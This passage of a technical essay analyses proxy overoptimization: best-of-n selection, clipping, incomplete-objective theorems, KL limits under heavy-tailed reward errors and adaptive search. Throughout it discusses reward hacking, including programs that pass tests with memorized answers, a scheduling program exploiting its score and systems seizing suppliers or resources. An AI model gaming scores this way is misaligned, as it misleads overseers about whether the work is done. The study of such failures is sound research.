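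### Breaking ties with more information

Random choice is only one way to break a tie. Suppose the chooser applies a further check to the top scorers, which a fraction a of exploits and a fraction b of honest solutions pass. The share of exploits becomes

a · p_exploit / (a · p_exploit + b · p_honest)

On the harder task above, a check that rejects 99% of exploits and no honest solutions reduces the share of exploits from 99% to 50%. To reduce that share to 1%, the check must reject 99.99% of exploits.

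Researchers have built such checks for SWE-bench, a benchmark in which models repair bugs in real software. *SWE-ABS* (2026) generates plausible but wrong repairs that pass the existing tests, then writes new tests that reject them. *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (2025) describes a tool that finds inputs on which two repairs behave differently, giving a reviewer concrete cases to judge. A second language model can also read the code. In the *EvilGenie* experiments, GPT-5 as a judge raised one false alarm on the clearly specified problems and missed no known case of cheating, though there were only about a dozen.

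A badly chosen tie-breaker is worse than choosing at random. A table of memorized answers usually runs faster than a real computation, so a developer who picks the fastest passing program will pick an exploit whenever the search has found one. On the easier task, this developer picks an exploit in 63% of searches with 10,000 candidates and in almost all searches with 100,000, compared with 9% under random choice. Search size matters again because picking the fastest program is a best-of-n search on speed among about nq candidates. Search size matters in this way for any numerical tie-breaker, and the earlier results about tails and errors apply to the tie-breaker's score.

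### Approaching the ceiling without reaching it

A reward model whose scores run from 0 to 1 may never give exactly 1. In that case no candidates tie at the ceiling, and a larger search keeps finding slightly higher scores. The result then depends on how densely the scores of each kind of candidate are concentrated just below the ceiling, which also determines the Weibull limit.

Hsu, Lei and Chen (2026), in *Best-of-Tails*, describe this crowding with a single number. For a response with score r, they take the gap 1 − r and assume that

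P(1 − r ≤ u) ≈ u^(1/κ)

for small u. If κ = 1, scores are uniform near the ceiling and one response in 100 scores above 0.99. If κ = 10, 63% do, and if κ = 1/2, only one in 10,000 does. Hsu and colleagues call the tail heavy when κ is large and light when κ is small. This differs from the usual definition, by which no bounded score is heavy-tailed. The connection is that 1/(1 − r) has a Pareto tail with index 1/κ, so a large κ means a heavy tail on that stretched scale.

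To estimate κ from a sample, they sort the scores from highest to lowest, r_(1), r_(2) and so on, and apply the Hill estimator, a standard tool for Pareto tails, to the top K:

κ ≈ (1/K) · Σ ln[(1 − r_(K+1)) / (1 − r_(i))], summed over i = 1 to K

If the three smallest gaps are 0.01, 0.02 and 0.04 and the next is 0.08, the estimate is (ln 8 + ln 4 + ln 2)/3, or about 1.4. Exact ties at the ceiling break the method, because a score of 1 leaves a gap of zero in the denominator. Ties just below the ceiling are more misleading. If the top K + 1 scores are all 0.9, every logarithm is zero, so the estimate is zero too. That is the value for the lightest possible tail, even though many responses share the top score. Anyone using this measure on capped ratings should count the ties first.

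Without ties, the share of searches that select an exploit can depend heavily on n. Suppose honest candidates have κ = 1/2, while one candidate in 10,000 is an exploit with κ = 1. Exploits are rare overall but relatively common very close to the ceiling. The search selects an exploit about 0.9% of the time with 10,000 candidates, 8% with a million, 55% with 100 million and 98% with 10 billion. If both kinds had the same κ, the share would settle at a constant, as it does with ties.

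### Clipping and squashing

Rounding the scores in the last example to two decimal places would stop the rise. Every candidate above 0.995 would tie at 1, and only about 2% of those are exploits. A developer can create such ties deliberately by clipping, which means treating every score above a cap c as c. A large search with random tie-breaking then returns a random candidate from those that score at least c, and its expected true value is E[V | U ≥ c].

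A ceiling on scores can work well against heavy-tailed errors. In the earlier example with normal true values and Student-t errors, the winner's expected value peaked at about 0.88 with around 20 candidates and fell to 0.035 with a million. If the developer clips scores at 2.5, a level that about one candidate in 14 exceeds, the expected value levels off at 0.93 as the search grows.

The cap has to be in the right place. Clipping at 1 gives 0.76, and clipping at 10 gives only 0.30. Clipping also lowers the result if the errors turn out to be harmless. With normal errors of the same variance, a search of a million candidates would reach 2.43 without a cap but only 0.86 with a cap of 2.5.

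Squashing passes each score through a smooth, increasing function with an upper limit, such as the logistic curve. This preserves the candidates' order, so it does not affect best-of-n unless rounding creates ties. It does affect training methods that maximize an average score, because one enormous score can no longer outweigh thousands of ordinary ones. Kwa and colleagues agree that a bounded reward prevents catastrophic Goodhart in that setting, but they warn that the developer must squash each score before averaging. If the developer squashes only the average, a few enormous scores can still raise the average as high as needed while most outputs stay the same.

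Kwa and colleagues' main reservation about clipping concerns goals whose true value is itself heavy-tailed. Suppose true values are Pareto with index 2 and minimum 1, and the scores are perfectly accurate. The best of a million candidates is typically worth about 1,000. If scores are clipped at 10, the search returns a candidate worth 20 on average, because all candidates worth 10 or more get the same score. Clipping does little harm when large values aren't important in themselves. As an example, they cite Atari games, where researchers routinely clip each change in the game's score to between −1 and 1.

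They contrast this with an agent that trades shares, where much of the result comes from a few huge gains and losses. If the developer clips the agent's daily profit to between −£1 and £1, a strategy that gains £1 on 99 days out of 100 and loses £1,000 on the other has an average score of 0.98, close to the maximum. The strategy actually loses about £9 a day on average, so the clipping has created an exploit.

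## What selection does to attributes the score leaves out

The clipped score left out the size of the trader's losses. Most scores leave out much more, because a candidate has many attributes and the score depends on only a few. A firm that hires by test score learns little about an applicant's honesty or patience, and nothing about their height. The effect of selection on such an attribute depends on how the attribute is related to the score in the base distribution.

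### Attributes unrelated to the score

Suppose height is independent of test score. The firm selects only on the score, so the winner's height has the same distribution as a random applicant's. If one applicant in 200 is over two metres tall, the winner has a 1 in 200 chance of being that tall, whether the firm tests ten people or ten million, and whatever the shape of the score's tail.

Selecting on a score can favor extreme values of an attribute even when the two are uncorrelated. Suppose the attribute always has the same size as the standardized score, but a coin toss decides its sign. Their correlation is zero, yet the highest-scoring of a million candidates typically has an attribute close to +4.9 or −4.9 standard deviations.

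### Attributes correlated with the score

Let W be an unscored attribute, and measure both W and the score U in standard deviations from their means. If they are jointly normal with correlation r, then

W = rU + ε

where ε is normal, has variance 1 − r² and is independent of U. Selection raises U and leaves ε as it was. Pham (2020), in *Sublinear Maximum Inner Product Search using Concomitants of Extreme Order Statistics*, credits David and Galambos with the resulting formulas for the winner, whose score is the maximum M_n:

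- E[W] = r · E[M_n]
- Var[W] = 1 − r² + r² · Var[M_n]

The best of a million normal scores averages 4.86. With r = 0.3, the winner's W averages about 1.5, with a standard deviation of 0.96, almost as large as a random candidate's. On average, the winner outranks about 85% of the field on W. The chance that its W exceeds 4.75 is about 1 in 3,400, compared with one in a million for a random candidate.

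More search adds little to the average shift, which is 0.75 with a hundred candidates and 1.8 with a billion. A shift of 3 would take about 10^23 candidates. If r is negative but has the same magnitude, the attribute falls by the same amounts.

These formulas depend on joint normality. Ledford and Tawn (1998) studied the winner's second attribute under several forms of dependence between extreme values, and the form can greatly change the result. Suppose one candidate in 10,000 has a score of 6 and a W of 6, while for everyone else the two are independent standard normals. The correlation is about 0.004, so the formula predicts that picking the top scorer from a million candidates shifts W by 0.02, but the top scorer almost always has a W of 6.

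### Attributes that compete for a fixed resource

Stuart Russell's remark in the first section, that optimizing some variables often pushes the unconstrained ones to extreme values, comes from *Of myths and moonshine* (2014). The remark is false for best-of-n when the unscored attributes are independent of the score, so it needs some link between them. In the same passage, reproduced in AI Impacts' *Stuart Russell's description of AI risk*, Russell argues that capable systems will acquire physical and computational resources to succeed at their tasks, and competition for those resources provides the link.

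Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, prove a theorem about this competition. Their model has five assumptions:

- A state of the world, s, is a list of d attributes. The true value V(s) is continuous and rises with every attribute.
- A state is possible only if C(s) ≤ 0, where the cost C is continuous and also rises with every attribute.
- Each attribute has a lower bound.
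- The proxy score is continuous and rises with every attribute it includes, but it leaves out at least one.
- The optimizer moves the world continuously through possible states until the score approaches its highest possible value.

If the state converges, every unscored attribute ends at its lower bound. If one were still above its bound, the optimizer could lower it slightly, spend the freed resources on a scored attribute and raise the score.

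True value isn't necessarily very low when one attribute is at its minimum, so the main theorem adds a condition. For every level v, the set of states with C(s) ≤ 0 and V(s) ≥ v must be compact (closed and bounded). Moving far enough in any direction then leads to a state that is either impossible or worth less than v. Under this condition, fully optimizing an incomplete score brings true value down to v or below if the lower bound of any one omitted attribute is low enough. This holds for every v, however low, every incomplete score and every attribute it leaves out. If the condition fails, the guarantee fails for at least one incomplete score.

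The proof starts from the state with the highest proxy score among those whose true value is at least v. Compactness ensures that such a state exists. From there, the optimizer can reach a higher score by lowering the unscored attribute and raising a scored one. An optimizer that approaches the maximum score must therefore eventually pass that state's score, and after that true value stays below v.

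Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate the model with a system that recommends content. Its four attributes are advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. True value is their sum, and their squares can add up to at most 100. The designers score only revenue and quality. One possible path, with a starting point chosen for easy arithmetic, is:

| Stage | Revenue and quality (each) | Diversity and well-being (each) | Proxy score | True value |
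|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 3 | 6 | 6 | 18 |
| Spare resources used up | 3.74 | 6 | 7.5 | 19.5 |
| True value at its highest | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| Proxy score at its highest | 7.07 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

The first gains come from using idle resources and from a worthwhile trade. The loss begins once the scored attributes have more than their share of the resources. The loss stops at 14.1 here because a squared cost only makes sense for attributes of zero or more. It can be unlimited only if attributes can keep getting worse without limit.

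Two remedies also follow from the model. The first is to forbid any change to the unscored attributes, so that every gain in a suitably chosen score is a gain in true value. In the example, the system would stop at 19.5. This remedy requires the optimizer to leave alone attributes that nobody has listed. The second is to keep revising the score to reward the attributes with the highest "sensitivity", the extra value per unit of extra cost. Revenue and quality have the highest sensitivity at the start, but all four are equal at 5, which is the time to stop. This remedy assumes that the optimizer wastes no resources and that people can revise the score faster than the world changes.

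The theorem describes the end of the optimization process, so it doesn't give the search size at which the harm begins. In best-of-n, a fixed budget makes the unscored attributes negatively correlated with the score. Suppose the attributes are normal with equal variances and a fixed total. With four attributes, two of them scored equally, each unscored one has a correlation of −0.58 with the score. On average, it falls by 1.4 standard deviations in a search of 100 candidates and by 2.8 in a search of a million. With 1,000 attributes and only one scored, each of the others falls by just 0.005 standard deviations in a search of a million, because the decrease is spread across 999 attributes. The optimizer in the theorem would drive all 999 to their minimum.

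### Replies and extensions

In *Against Proxy Optimization*, Neth objects that compactness is the wrong condition. His example has two attributes, happiness x and beauty y, neither of which can be negative. True value is x + y, the score is x alone, and the resource limit is 2^x + 2^y ≤ 20. Maximizing the score raises x to about 4.25 and pushes y to its lower bound of 0. How bad the result can be depends on that bound. Here true value ends at about 4.25, which is a loss for a world that started with 3 of each attribute (a total of 6) but a small gain for one that started with 2 of each (a total of 4). Compactness holds in both cases, so it does not establish that optimization makes things worse than before.

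Neth also considers the condition too strong, since it excludes every measure of true value that has a floor. If nothing can be worth less than zero, the set of states worth at least zero includes states with arbitrarily low attributes, so it is not compact. Putting x + y through an S-shaped curve between 0 and 1 creates such a floor without changing which states are better, and the same harmful choice still occurs. The theorem's "however low" therefore depends on an assumption about how bad things can get, and a reader can reject that assumption and still accept that competition causes harm.

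Scoring every attribute does not remove the problem if the score weighs them wrongly. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) considers scores that rise with every attribute people care about, when those attributes are bounded. It proves that unlimited optimization of some such score leads to a true value of η or less exactly when some state on the Pareto frontier is worth η or less. The frontier is the set of states where no attribute can rise unless another falls. In the recommendation example, it includes a state with revenue at 10 and everything else at zero. A badly weighted score that includes all four attributes can therefore end at a true value of 10, which is worse than the 14.1 from ignoring two of them. Cross and colleagues stress that they prove only that such scores exist, so how often training would produce one remains an open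 question.

Another extension, *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026), gives conditions under which random or simple behavior is safe and catastrophe comes from competence. For example, an untrained humanoid robot falls over and lies there, whereas a superintelligent one that maximizes a random reward function might rearrange the world. Under these conditions, limiting an AI's capabilities by the right amount avoids catastrophe and still produces valuable outcomes, which supports the bounded-search objection in principle. But the dangerous agent in the model knows its environment and finds the exact policy that maximizes its score, so the result doesn't directly give a safe number of candidates.

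Russell's remark has also drawn replies. *AGI is likely to be cautious* argues that extreme values are likely only when a system knows its environment perfectly. *Dangerous optimisation includes variance minimisation* considers a system with an ordinary target, such as making 15 widgets, and finds that uncertainty can create a new extreme. If the score is −(w − 15)², where w is the number of widgets, its expected value is

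−Var(w) − (E[w] − 15)²

A plan that averages 15 widgets with a standard deviation of 3 has an expected score of −9. Taking control of every supplier might cut the standard deviation to 0.1 and raise the expected score to −0.01. The score depends on the variance even though nobody listed it as a goal, so a search would favor plans that reduce it.

### Why every candidate is extreme somewhere

A candidate with d independent standard normal attributes can be treated as a point in d-dimensional space. Each squared attribute averages 1, so the squared distance from the mean averages d, and when d is large the distance itself is usually close to √d. With a million attributes, almost every candidate lies about 1,000 units from the mean, with a standard deviation of about 0.7.

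A score that is a weighted sum of the attributes corresponds to one direction in this space. Keeping the best of a million candidates moves the winner by about 4.9 units in that direction and leaves all the perpendicular directions unchanged. The winner's typical distance from the mean rises from 1,000 to 1,000.01. If the score weighs all million attributes equally, each of them shifts by only about 0.005 standard deviations. (Independent draws impose this limit, and a search that follows gradients can move many attributes together.)

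A random plan is already extreme in some respects. Out of a million attributes, about seven are more than 4.5 standard deviations from their means, and the most extreme is typically about 5 standard deviations away. The chance that a plan stays within 4 standard deviations on every attribute is about 3 × 10^(−28). Examining enough attributes of any plan, whether selected or picked at random, would therefore turn up something very unusual, so an extreme value on some attribute is not a sign of danger. The danger depends on whether the score selects for a harmful attribute and on how steeply the harm grows with that attribute.

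### When harm grows exponentially with a normal attribute

Harm need not be proportional to the attribute that causes it. If harm equals h · e^(cW), where W is a standard normal attribute and h and c are positive constants, then it is lognormal and therefore heavy-tailed, even though both W and the score have light tails.

If W has correlation r with the score, then among candidates with a score of t it is normal with mean rt and variance 1 − r². The average of e^(cW) for a normal W with mean m and variance s² is e^(cm + c²s²/2), which gives

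E[harm | U = t] / E[harm] = e^(crt − c²r²/2)

When r = 0, this ratio is 1 for every score, so selection does not change expected harm, no matter how steeply harm grows. When r is positive, expected harm rises exponentially with the score.

For example, let the score measure a candidate's benefit exactly, in standard deviations, and let true value be benefit minus harm. Each extra standard deviation of W multiplies the harm by ten, so c is about 2.3. A random candidate's expected harm is only 0.01. The winner's expected true value is then:

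| Correlation of W with the score | n = 100 | n = 1 million | n = 1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.5 | 4.9 | 6.1 |
| 0.3 | 2.5 | 4.6 | 5.6 |
| 0.6 | 2.4 | 1.5 | −12 |

A correlation of 0.3 lowers expected value only slightly in any feasible search. At 0.6, expected value peaks at about 3.0 with roughly 6,000 candidates, then collapses as the search grows. With a billion candidates, the typical winner still has a value of about 2.9, but the average is far lower because about 36% of winners do more harm than good and a few of them do enormous harm.

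The error in this example, score minus true value, is the harm, so it has a heavy tail in all three rows. Kwa and colleagues' theorem does not apply because it requires errors that are independent of true value. In the top row, the error is independent of the score rather than of true value, and selection works well. A developer who examined only the scores would see the same normal distribution in every row. To tell the rows apart, the developer would have to measure W, or the harm, in high-scoring candidates.

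## Counting search effort in candidates and in KL divergence

The examples so far have counted search effort in candidates. Developers who train a model on a proxy score often measure it instead by how far the model's outputs have moved from the base distribution, usually using Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. "Limited search" can mean few candidates or a small divergence. The two limits are nearly equivalent when scores are normally distributed, but when scores have heavy tails, the average score can be enormous even if the divergence is tiny.

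### The divergence of a best-of-n search

Let Q(y) be the probability of an output y under the base distribution, and P(y) its probability after selection or training. The KL divergence is

D(P‖Q) = Σ P(y) · ln(P(y)/Q(y))

The ratio P(y)/Q(y) is the factor by which selection has multiplied the probability of y, and the divergence is the average logarithm of that factor over the selected outputs. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. If selection keeps only outputs from a set that had a probability of 1 in 100, and leaves their relative probabilities unchanged, the factor is 100 for every output kept and the divergence is ln 100, or about 4.6 nats.

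For best-of-n, replace each candidate's score with w, the fraction of base draws that score no higher. For a random candidate, w is uniform between 0 and 1. The winner's w is at most x with probability x^n, so its density is n·w^(n−1), which is also the factor by which selection multiplies the candidate's probability. The winner's ln w averages −1/n, which gives

D = ln n + (n − 1) · E[ln w] = ln n − (n − 1)/n

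The KL divergence is 0.19 nats for two candidates, 3.6 for a hundred, 5.9 for a thousand and 12.8 for a million, whatever the shape of the score's tail.

The derivation assumes that candidates never tie or repeat. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, prove that the formula is only an upper bound when they do. In their example, a model gives one of two answers with equal probability, and one answer scores higher. The true divergence never exceeds ln 2, about 0.69 nats, while the formula grows without limit. They show that the formula is accurate when n² times the probability of the most likely output is far below 1, which is more plausible for long answers than for a yes or a no. Ties at the maximum score also limit the divergence. If one program in 100 passes its tests and the developer chooses at random among those that pass,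 the divergence levels off at about 4.6 nats however many programs the search examines.

### What a small divergence allows

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a developer trains a language model to raise its average score from a reward model, usually minus a penalty of β times the KL divergence. Developers hope that the reward model is accurate for outputs like the ones it was trained on, so a model that stays close to the base distribution will not exploit its errors. Kwa and colleagues ask whether a small divergence limits how far the score can rise.

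Their Theorem 2 says that it does for light tails. If the base distribution of scores is light-tailed, a limit on the divergence also limits the average score, and the gain over the base average shrinks to zero as the divergence does. A short way to see this uses an inequality that appears in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, by Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026). If μ is the base average and K is the divergence, then for every positive λ

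gain ≤ (K + ln E[e^(λ(U − μ))]) / λ

where the average on the right is over the base distribution. For a light-tailed score that average is finite for some λ, so the gain has a limit. For a normal score with standard deviation σ, the logarithm equals λ²σ²/2, and the best choice of λ gives

gain ≤ σ√(2K)

A best-of-1,000 search, at 5.9 nats, could therefore gain at most 3.44 standard deviations. It gains 3.24, so best-of-n comes close to the largest gain possible for its divergence.

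For a heavy-tailed score, the average of e^(λU) is infinite for every positive λ, so the inequality gives no limit on the mean. Theorem 1 shows that no such limit exists, because for any heavy-tailed base distribution with a finite mean, any target M and any positive ε, some distribution has a mean above M and a KL divergence from the base below ε.

The proof constructs one. Take a base mean of zero, pick a high threshold t, and raise the total probability of scores above t to c/t, without changing the relative probabilities on either side. Scores above t average more than t, so they contribute more than c to the new mean. The divergence is at most about

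(c/t) · ln(1/P(U > t))

For an exponential score with mean 1, the negative natural logarithm of the probability of exceeding a threshold t equals t, so raising the threshold by c takes about c more nats of KL divergence wherever the threshold starts. For a heavy-tailed score, this logarithm grows more slowly than t, so the same increase takes less additional KL divergence at higher thresholds.

Suppose the error has a Student-t distribution with 3 degrees of freedom, as in the earlier example of a normal value with a heavy-tailed error. For large x, the probability that the error exceeds x is about 1.1/x³, and errors above a high threshold t average 1.5t. Each row of the table describes a distribution that raises the average error from 0 to about 15.

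| Threshold | Probability moved above it | Divergence (nats) | Independent draws needed, on average, to find one such error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 1.05 | 900,000 |
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.15 | 900 million |
| 1 million | 0.001% | 0.0003 | 9 × 10^17 |

A normal error with the same standard deviation, √3, would need 15²/(2 × 3) = 37.5 nats to reach the same average.

Theorem 3 extends the result to language models, which produce text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Kwa and colleagues first reweight whole texts as in Theorem 1. They then give each next token its probability under the reweighted distribution, given the text so far, so the resulting model produces exactly that distribution. If the base model's rewards are heavy-tailed with a finite mean, then for any reward target and any positive limit on average divergence per token, some model has an average reward above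 the target and a divergence below the limit. The training objective therefore has no maximum, whatever the weight β on the penalty.

Almost none of this gain is in true value if true value is light-tailed. If true values are standard normal, a divergence of 0.0003 nats can move their average by at most about 0.024 in either direction, so nearly all of the 15 points are error. Unlike the earlier theorems on best-of-n, this bound doesn't require the error to be independent of the true value. It also means a small divergence can't lower the average of a light-tailed value much. If harm is heavy-tailed, as in the previous section's lognormal example, Theorem 1 applies to harm, and a small divergence puts no limit on expected harm.

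### Existing is not the same as being found

In the last two columns of the table, the number of draws rises as the divergence falls. Between the second and third rows, the divergence falls by a factor of about 500 and the number of draws rises by a factor of a billion. A machine that scored a billion candidates per second would need about 29 years to find one error above a million. Theorem 1 proves that a suitable distribution exists, but nobody can sample from it without first finding the outputs whose probability it raises.

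The difference is in how much the probability of individual outputs rises. The distribution in the second row makes errors above 1,000 about 9 million times as likely as before, whereas best-of-n multiplies an output's probability by n·w^(n−1), which is never more than n. For non-negative scores with a finite mean, the winner's average score is therefore at most n times the base average. With the Student-t error, best-of-n needs about 1,250 candidates to reach an average of 15, and has a divergence of 6.1 nats. The number of candidates is modest, but the divergence is about 40 times that in the second row and 20,000 times that in the third.

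With normal errors, best-of-n would need more than 10^17 candidates and 39 nats, close to the minimum of 37.5, to reach an average error of 15. That average is therefore out of reach whether effort is counted in candidates or in nats. With Student-t errors, even a limit of one nat allows both the second and third rows, while a limit of 100 candidates keeps the average error below about 7.

A sharper bound exists for some heavy tails. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, study sub-Weibull scores, which satisfy

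P(|U| ≥ x) ≤ 2·exp(−(x/s)^θ)

for some positive scale s and exponent θ. Normal scores have θ = 2, exponential scores have θ = 1, and values of θ below 1 allow heavy tails such as exp(−√x). For these scores, the gain from best-of-n is at most of order (ln n)^(1/θ). Since the divergence of best-of-n is close to ln n − 1 for large n, its score can't grow without limit while the divergence stays small.

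Student-t, Pareto and lognormal scores have tails too heavy for this result, so only the cruder factor-of-n bound applies to them. The theorem also bounds only the proxy score, so best-of-n can still lose its whole advantage in true value when errors are heavy-tailed, as the earlier section on large errors explained.

Zhang and colleagues also describe a mixed selector, which runs a large search a small fraction of the time and otherwise picks a candidate at random. Such a selector can do a great deal of search while its divergence stays small. Suppose a system does this with the Student-t error, choosing the best of a billion candidates with probability 1% and a single random candidate otherwise. Its average error is about 14 and its divergence is about 0.14 nats, less than the 0.19 nats of choosing the better of two candidates, yet it examines an average of ten million candidates per question.

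Their proposed remedy is to replace KL with the Rényi divergence of some order a above 1:

D_a(P‖Q) = (1/(a − 1)) · ln Σ P(y) · (P(y)/Q(y))^(a−1)

This divergence gives more weight to outputs whose probability has risen by a large factor. At order 2, the distributions in the second and third rows of the table have divergences of about 11.4 and 18.3 nats, so the more extreme one now has the larger divergence. Zhang and colleagues prove that a limit on this divergence also limits the average of a sub-Weibull score.

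They tested the idea by training a small language model on reward scores raised to powers of up to 10, keeping each score's sign, to make the tails heavier. With a KL penalty, ratings from a stronger reward model rose and then collapsed. With Rényi penalties of orders 2 to 10, they generally rose and levelled off. The comparison probably favours the Rényi penalties somewhat, because they used the same penalty weight throughout and the Rényi divergence is never smaller than KL at these orders, so some of the stability may come from a stronger penalty.

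### Gao, Schulman and Hilton's experiment

The best-known measurements of true value against KL divergence come from Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Collecting enough human judgements would have been too expensive, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters instead and called its score the gold score. This model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, to predict its preferences. They then optimized answers from GPT-3 models against these proxies, using either best-of-n or reinforcement learning, and recorded how the gold score changed.

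In both cases the gold score rose and then fell. With d for the square root of the KL divergence, they fitted these curves to the gain in gold score:

- Best-of-n: d(α − β·d)
- Reinforcement learning: d(α − β·ln d)

The constants α and β differ between the two methods and depend on the reward model. Larger reward models had a smaller β for best-of-n, so their gold scores fell more slowly. Gao and colleagues chose the first curve based on searches of up to 1,000 candidates, then tested it on searches of up to 60,000 (about 10 nats), where it predicted the results well.

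The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to zero at twice that distance, which is four times the KL divergence. If the peak came at 1,000 candidates, or 5.9 nats, the gain would not fall to zero until about 24 nats, or roughly 50 billion candidates. That is far outside the tested range, so the curve is weak evidence about searches on that scale. A limited search can still easily go past the peak, where the gain starts to shrink.

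Reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-n for the same change in gold score, both while the gold score was rising and while it was falling. The divergence of best-of-n grows with the logarithm of n. In reinforcement learning, each step modifies the result of the previous one, and without a KL penalty the divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of steps. When Gao and colleagues plotted the gold score against the proxy score instead of KL divergence, the curves for the two methods were much more similar, though reinforcement learning reached a higher peak.

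"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" concluded that KL divergence is unsuitable for comparing the amount of optimization between methods. A model can also diverge far from its starting point without pursuing the score at all. If it starts every answer with a phrase it used to choose once in a million times, that alone adds 13.8 nats, more than a best-of-a-million search. In the paper's experiments, adding a KL penalty didn't improve the gold score available at a given divergence. It had the same effect as stopping the training early, although the paper cautioned that this result could depend on the training settings.

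The gold score is itself a proxy and can rank a wrong answer above a right one. For the sample question "What is full of holes but still holds water?", the best of 10 answers was the correct one, a sponge, with a gold score of 0.48. The best of 100 was a muddled sentence about a tornado, which scored −0.34. The best of 30,000 described a pothole and scored 0.55, higher than the sponge. The experiment measures a small model's errors relative to a large model, so it misses any errors the two share.

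### Confirmations and revisions

Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) later examined methods that train a language model directly on preferences, with no separate reward model, in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*. According to Aouad and colleagues, the results show the same rise and fall, in an inverted U.

Aouad and colleagues repeated the best-of-n part of the 2022 experiment with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion. They also offer an explanation for the initial rise in proportion to √K. If true values are normal, the bound σ√(2K) applies to them as well as to scores, and selecting with a good proxy gives a true value within a constant factor of that bound.

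They add a second limit, which comes from the training data. In their model, true values are independent of each other, so M comparisons provide information about at most 2M answers. If each answer has probability p of being relevant to a given question, the gain in true value is at most

σ√(2 · min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)})

Once K exceeds the second term, further optimization can't raise this limit. With p = 1, going from 30,000 to 300,000 comparisons raises the data limit by only about 10%. The theoretical model mostly leaves out the fact that real reward models can generalize from one answer to similar ones. The bound explains only a rise and a ceiling. Explaining the later fall requires a proxy whose errors mislead the search.

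In the experiments, the highest gold score grew very slowly with the number of comparisons, M. For the smallest proxy, a curve in √(ln M) explained 99.2% of the variation, while one in √M explained only 80.3%. A curve in ln M explained 99.0%, so the fits for that proxy are too close to tell which logarithmic form is right. The pattern persisted when Aouad and colleagues added noise that reversed a third of the preference labels.

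Instead of running reinforcement learning, they reweighted 8,192 stored answers per question, giving higher-scoring answers more probability. This approximates the ideal result of training with a KL penalty, but it can't produce an answer that wasn't among the independent samples. Actual training updates the model as it goes, so the model can come to produce answers often that the base model would almost never have produced.

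## Why independent sampling understates adaptive search

Best-of-n sampling draws each candidate independently. An adaptive search uses earlier scores or gradients to choose what to try next, so small gains can add up over many trials. A few hundred adaptive trials can reach scores that no feasible number of independent draws would.

### A score with 400 small parts

Suppose each candidate has 400 independent standard normal coordinates, z_1 to z_400, and its proxy score is their normalized sum:

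U = (z_1 + z_2 + … + z_400) / √400

Dividing by √400 = 20 makes U a standard normal score. An independent draw exceeds 10 about once in 10^23 attempts, so a machine that scored a billion candidates per second would need about four million years to find a score above 10.

Adding half a standard deviation to every coordinate also raises the score by 10:

400 × 0.5 / 20 = 10

A program that can compute the gradient finds this shift almost at once. The score rises by 1/20 for each unit of any coordinate, so the gradient has length 1. A step of length 1 along the gradient adds 0.05 to every coordinate and 1 to the score, so ten steps add 10 to the score.

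No single coordinate looks unusual after the shift. The largest of the 400 typically rises from about 3.0 to 3.5, and about one random candidate in 11 has a coordinate above 3.5. Only the average is clearly unusual, at about 0.5, because the averages of random candidates have a standard deviation of 0.05.

Shifting the whole base distribution in this way takes 50 nats of KL divergence, the minimum for a gain of 10 under the earlier bound, σ√(2K). That bound still applies when search follows the gradient, but reaching 50 nats then takes little computation.

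Adaptive search can quickly reach some harms that independent sampling is very unlikely to reach. In the earlier example of exponentially growing harm, the harmful attribute had a correlation of 0.3 with the score, so shifting it by 3 standard deviations would take about 10^23 independent samples. If that attribute is also a weighted sum of the coordinates, ten gradient steps produce the same shift. Each standard deviation multiplies the harm by ten, so expected harm rises from 0.01 to 10 and cancels the gain in benefit.

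### What each method carries forward

Most adaptive methods don't need the gradient of the score. The table lists counts for several of them on the 400-coordinate example. These counts depend on the chosen step sizes, so they are not a ranking of the methods.

| Method | What it carries from one trial to the next | Average score reached |
|---|---|---|
| Best-of-n | Nothing, except a record of the best | 4.9 with a million candidates |
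| Gradient ascent | The current candidate | 10 after 10 steps |
| Hill climbing | The best candidate so far | 11.3 after 400 trials |
| Evolutionary search | A group of survivors | 10 after 4,000 candidates |
| Tree search | The best unfinished candidates | 11.3 after 800 partial candidates |
| Reinforcement learning | The model's parameters | 10 after 1,000 trials |

In hill climbing, the program starts from a random candidate, redraws one coordinate at a time and keeps the new value only if the score rises. After one pass, every coordinate is the higher of two draws, which averages 0.56. Because each coordinate adds to the score separately, the program finds the best of the 2^400 combinations of old and new values after scoring 401 candidates. Independent sampling would need about 10^29 draws to reach the same score.

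*Hill Sampling for Test-Time Scaling* (Beck, Ogren and Kobren, 2026) applies the same idea to computer programs. In each round, a language model with fixed parameters writes 64 or 512 edits of the best program so far, and the best edit replaces that program if it scores at least as well.

An evolutionary search keeps several of its best candidates and makes new ones by changing or combining them. The simplest version keeps only the best one. Suppose each round makes 100 copies of it and adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to every coordinate. The best copy scores about 0.25 higher than the original, so 40 rounds raise the score by about 10. The best of 4,000 independent candidates would score only 3.6 on average.

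In an evolutionary search, the descendants of a successful exploit can take over the population. *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens* (Oved, Pony and colleagues, 2026) describes a task in which programs had to schedule 300 transactions. The best program scored about five times as high as the baseline by scheduling only three. In the worst run, the 69 top-ranked programs all used the same exploit.

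Tree search builds each candidate in steps, scores the unfinished versions and extends only the promising ones. In the example, the program fills in one coordinate at a time, drawing two values for each and keeping the better one. According to *Self-Improving Language Models with Bidirectional Evolutionary Search* (2026), tree search can need fewer samples than best-of-n when the step scores are informative. Splitting, a method for estimating the probability of rare failures, also restarts from promising intermediate states.

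### Why trials in training accumulate

Reinforcement learning changes the distribution that later candidates come from. In the example, let m_i be the current mean of coordinate i. After each trial, a simple training rule makes the update

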